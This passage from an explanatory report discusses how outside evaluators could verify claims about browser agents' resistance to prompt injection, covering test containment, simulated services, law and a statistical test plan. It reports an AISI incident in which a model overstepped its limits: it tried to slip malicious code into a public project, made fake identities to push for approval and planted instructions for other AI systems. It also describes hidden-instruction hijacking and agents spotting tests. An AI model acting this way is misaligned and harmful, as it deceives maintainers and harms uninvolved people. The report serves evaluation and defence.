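Even with full access to logs, investigators can't tell from them what the agent would have done if the page had been different, because logs record only what happened. According to The Decoder, METR has called for investigators to be able to run every model involved, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations and search the training data for related cases. For a prompt injection claim, that would mean replaying the successful attacks with small changes to learn whether a failure was isolated or part of a wider weakness.

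To keep up with frequent product updates, Brundage and colleagues suggest automated checks for the parts of a system that change fastest, a new review after each major release, and deeper assessments once or twice a year. A browser agent could have a short weekly test that repeats the same private scenarios. The test would be too small to establish that the attack success rate is low, but it could quickly reveal that an update had raised the rate sharply.

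### Containing the test

A test on the live internet can harm people who never agreed to take part. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking exercise 122 times with internet access on and the developers' cyber classifiers off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) records 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations in ten of the runs. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to push for its approval. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

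Prompt injection tests carry a similar risk. If a tester plants hidden instructions on a public page, a stranger's agent may read them. A hijacked test agent with a working email account can also write to real people. In the AISI incident, the agent similarly planted instructions where it expected other AI systems to find them.

Anthropic's current conditions for cyber testers would also suit many agent tests. By default, the test environment should have no internet access and connect only to the model. Before the test, testers should have the model try to escape under close supervision and confirm that each task has a solution. During the test, a monitor should end any run that goes out of bounds. Anthropic also advises testers to tell the model "You should not access the internet" instead of saying that it has no access, since that may be false.

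A hijacking test might have to depart from that last piece of advice, because an explicit list of forbidden actions could alert the agent that it is being tested or make it more cautious than it would be with an ordinary user. It is safer to enforce the limits in the surrounding software and give the agent the same instructions it would have in customer use.

*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 50 simulated services, including imitations of Gmail, PayPal and Slack. A tester can reset each service to a saved state, replay a run exactly and check whether, for example, an unauthorized payment went through. The simulations are good enough to expose many failures. Attacks succeeded more than 25% of the time even against Claude Code, the most resistant agent in the study. But an imitation can omit a feature that matters in the real service,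 and agents may recognize it as a test.

### Laws, codes and agreements

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more demanding of developers than the American state laws. Signing is voluntary, but companies can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter commits signatories to have qualified outside evaluators test their most capable models for systemic risks, with exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for companies that can't find suitable evaluators. The listed risks are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Agent hijacking isn't listed, though a signatory could identify it as an additional risk.

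California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, to report the extent to which outside evaluators took part in assessing it, but it doesn't require them to use outside evaluators. The law focuses on catastrophes, which it defines as incidents involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. An incident in which a hijacked agent forwards a building firm's invoices would fall far below that threshold.

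Brundage and colleagues assess SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act together, and judge that the two laws partly cover misuse and unintended system behaviour, while the EU code covers both fully. These categories are too broad to settle whether a rule covers hijacking, which the attacker intends but no one else does. Neither the two laws nor the EU code set a test for hijacking or a maximum attack success rate.

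Existing technical standards don't verify the results of developers' safety tests. Anthropic is certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organization manages AI, but that certification covers its management system and doesn't show that an attack success rate is correct. AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, comes closer to what a reader of a safety test needs, because it calls for disclosure of who did the evaluation, what it covered, what access the evaluators had and what limits applied to publication. Saban notes that prompt injection is named in a NIST security taxonomy and tops a list of risks from OWASP, a software security organization. Both documents describe the danger without setting a pass mark.

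Government institutes have done more about agent hijacking than legislators have. In 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements that gave the US institute, now CAISI, access to major models before and after release. The UK institute also depends on cooperation from developers, who have trusted it to switch off their cyber classifiers. Both institutes have worked on hijacking tests, and CAISI has published comparisons. But these arrangements are voluntary, so a developer that expected a bad result could decline to take part. No law discussed here would require it to measure how easily attackers can hijack its agent.

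### Protection for researchers

A researcher who attacks a browser agent without permission may break the developer's terms of service and could face a lawsuit or lose the account needed for the work. Since 2022, the US Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law, but that policy doesn't stop a company from suing.

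Signatories to the EU code promise not to retaliate against independent evaluators who test their models and publish the results, provided the evaluators meet certain conditions, such as not misusing confidential user data. A signatory normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days after learning of the findings. The promise covers evaluations of systemic risk, so a researcher who showed that an agent leaks email might not qualify.

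Companies also make their own commitments, such as Anthropic's public policy and form for reporting vulnerabilities. But a developer can waive only its own legal claims. The Atlas attacks involved WhatsApp messages and Amazon orders, and OpenAI's permission would not have bound either company. This is another reason to test on simulated services where they are good enough.

Brundage and colleagues propose a legal *safe harbour*, which would protect researchers and auditors from liability if they follow recognized good practice. Auditors usually have far less money than the companies they assess, and one large claim could ruin them, so without protection they may refuse to assess the riskiest systems. But a safe harbour without containment rules could leave nobody responsible for an incident like AISI's.

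### A worked specification

Suppose a developer claims that an attacker with ten attempts can succeed against its released browser agent in fewer than 1% of scenarios when the default safeguards are on. An outside verifier could test this claim as follows.

The two parties first write down what the claim covers: the kinds of user task and website, the places where an attacker can write, and the harmful goals. The verifier then builds a large pool of scenarios within those limits and draws 299 at random. If the true share of breakable scenarios were 1%, the chance of finding none in 299 would be

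0.99^299 = 4.95%

To show with 95% one-sided confidence that attacks succeed less than 1% of the time, an evaluation needs at least 299 scenarios and no successful attacks. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no successful attacks would be just under 5% with 299 scenarios and just over 5% with 298. The scenarios must also be independent, not reworded copies of one another. Anthropic's 110 browser scenarios are too few to support this claim, even with no successful attacks.

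The developer freezes the product during the test and records the version of the model, the harness and each safeguard. Runs in which another model answers also count toward the results.

An outside team that has never supplied attacks to the developer acts as the attacker. It receives a full description of the safeguards and practises for two weeks on the same version of the product, using a separate set of scenarios. It then gets ten attempts at each of the 299 test scenarios. Between attempts, it can review the agent's visible actions but not its private reasoning. Other limits on the attacker would be just as legitimate, but the claim holds only for those the parties wrote down.

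The verifier also needs to know that the test can detect a failure. It runs every scenario once without an attack to confirm that the agent can do the user's task, and checks the logs of the attacked runs to confirm that the agent read the attacker's text. It also carries out the harmful action itself in a sample of scenarios to see whether the checker detects it. If the checker catches only 90% of successful attacks, the verifier needs 332 scenarios instead of 299. People read every run that the checker marks as a successful attack and a random sample of the rest.

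Before the test starts, the parties choose one row of this table. Each row gives 95% confidence that the true share is below 1%.

| Broken scenarios allowed | Scenarios needed | Chance of passing if the true share is 0.1% | Chance of passing if it is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% | 32% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% | 39% |

An agent that comfortably meets the claim, with a true share of 0.1%, would still fail the smallest test about a quarter of the time. A developer that is confident in its product should therefore be willing to pay for a larger test.

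A failed test doesn't necessarily disprove the claim. If the attacker breaks one scenario out of 299, the true share could be as high as about 1.6% or well below 1%. Only seven or more broken scenarios would be clear evidence against the claim. The verifier should report one to six as "not verified" and publish the count.

The parties register the plan publicly before the first run and agree that the verifier will publish the result whatever it is. Without that rule, a developer could commission tests until its agent passed one. An agent whose true share was exactly 1% would pass a single test about 5% of the time, but at least one of ten such tests about 40% of the time.

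Computing would be a small part of the cost. Running each of 299 scenarios ten times makes 2,990 runs. At the ten cents a run that Saban paid, that would cost about $300, though longer tasks on newer models would cost more. Building the scenarios takes much more work. Chen and colleagues spent more than 16,000 expert hours on a platform and benchmark with 6,682 tasks, or about 2.4 hours per task. At that rate, 299 scenarios would take about 700 hours, and a small project without an existing platform would probably need more.

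The published result should name the product version tested. It should expire when the developer changes the model, the harness or a safeguard in a way that could affect the rate. To renew it, the verifier would need 299 new scenarios, because the developer could by then have trained its agent on the old ones.
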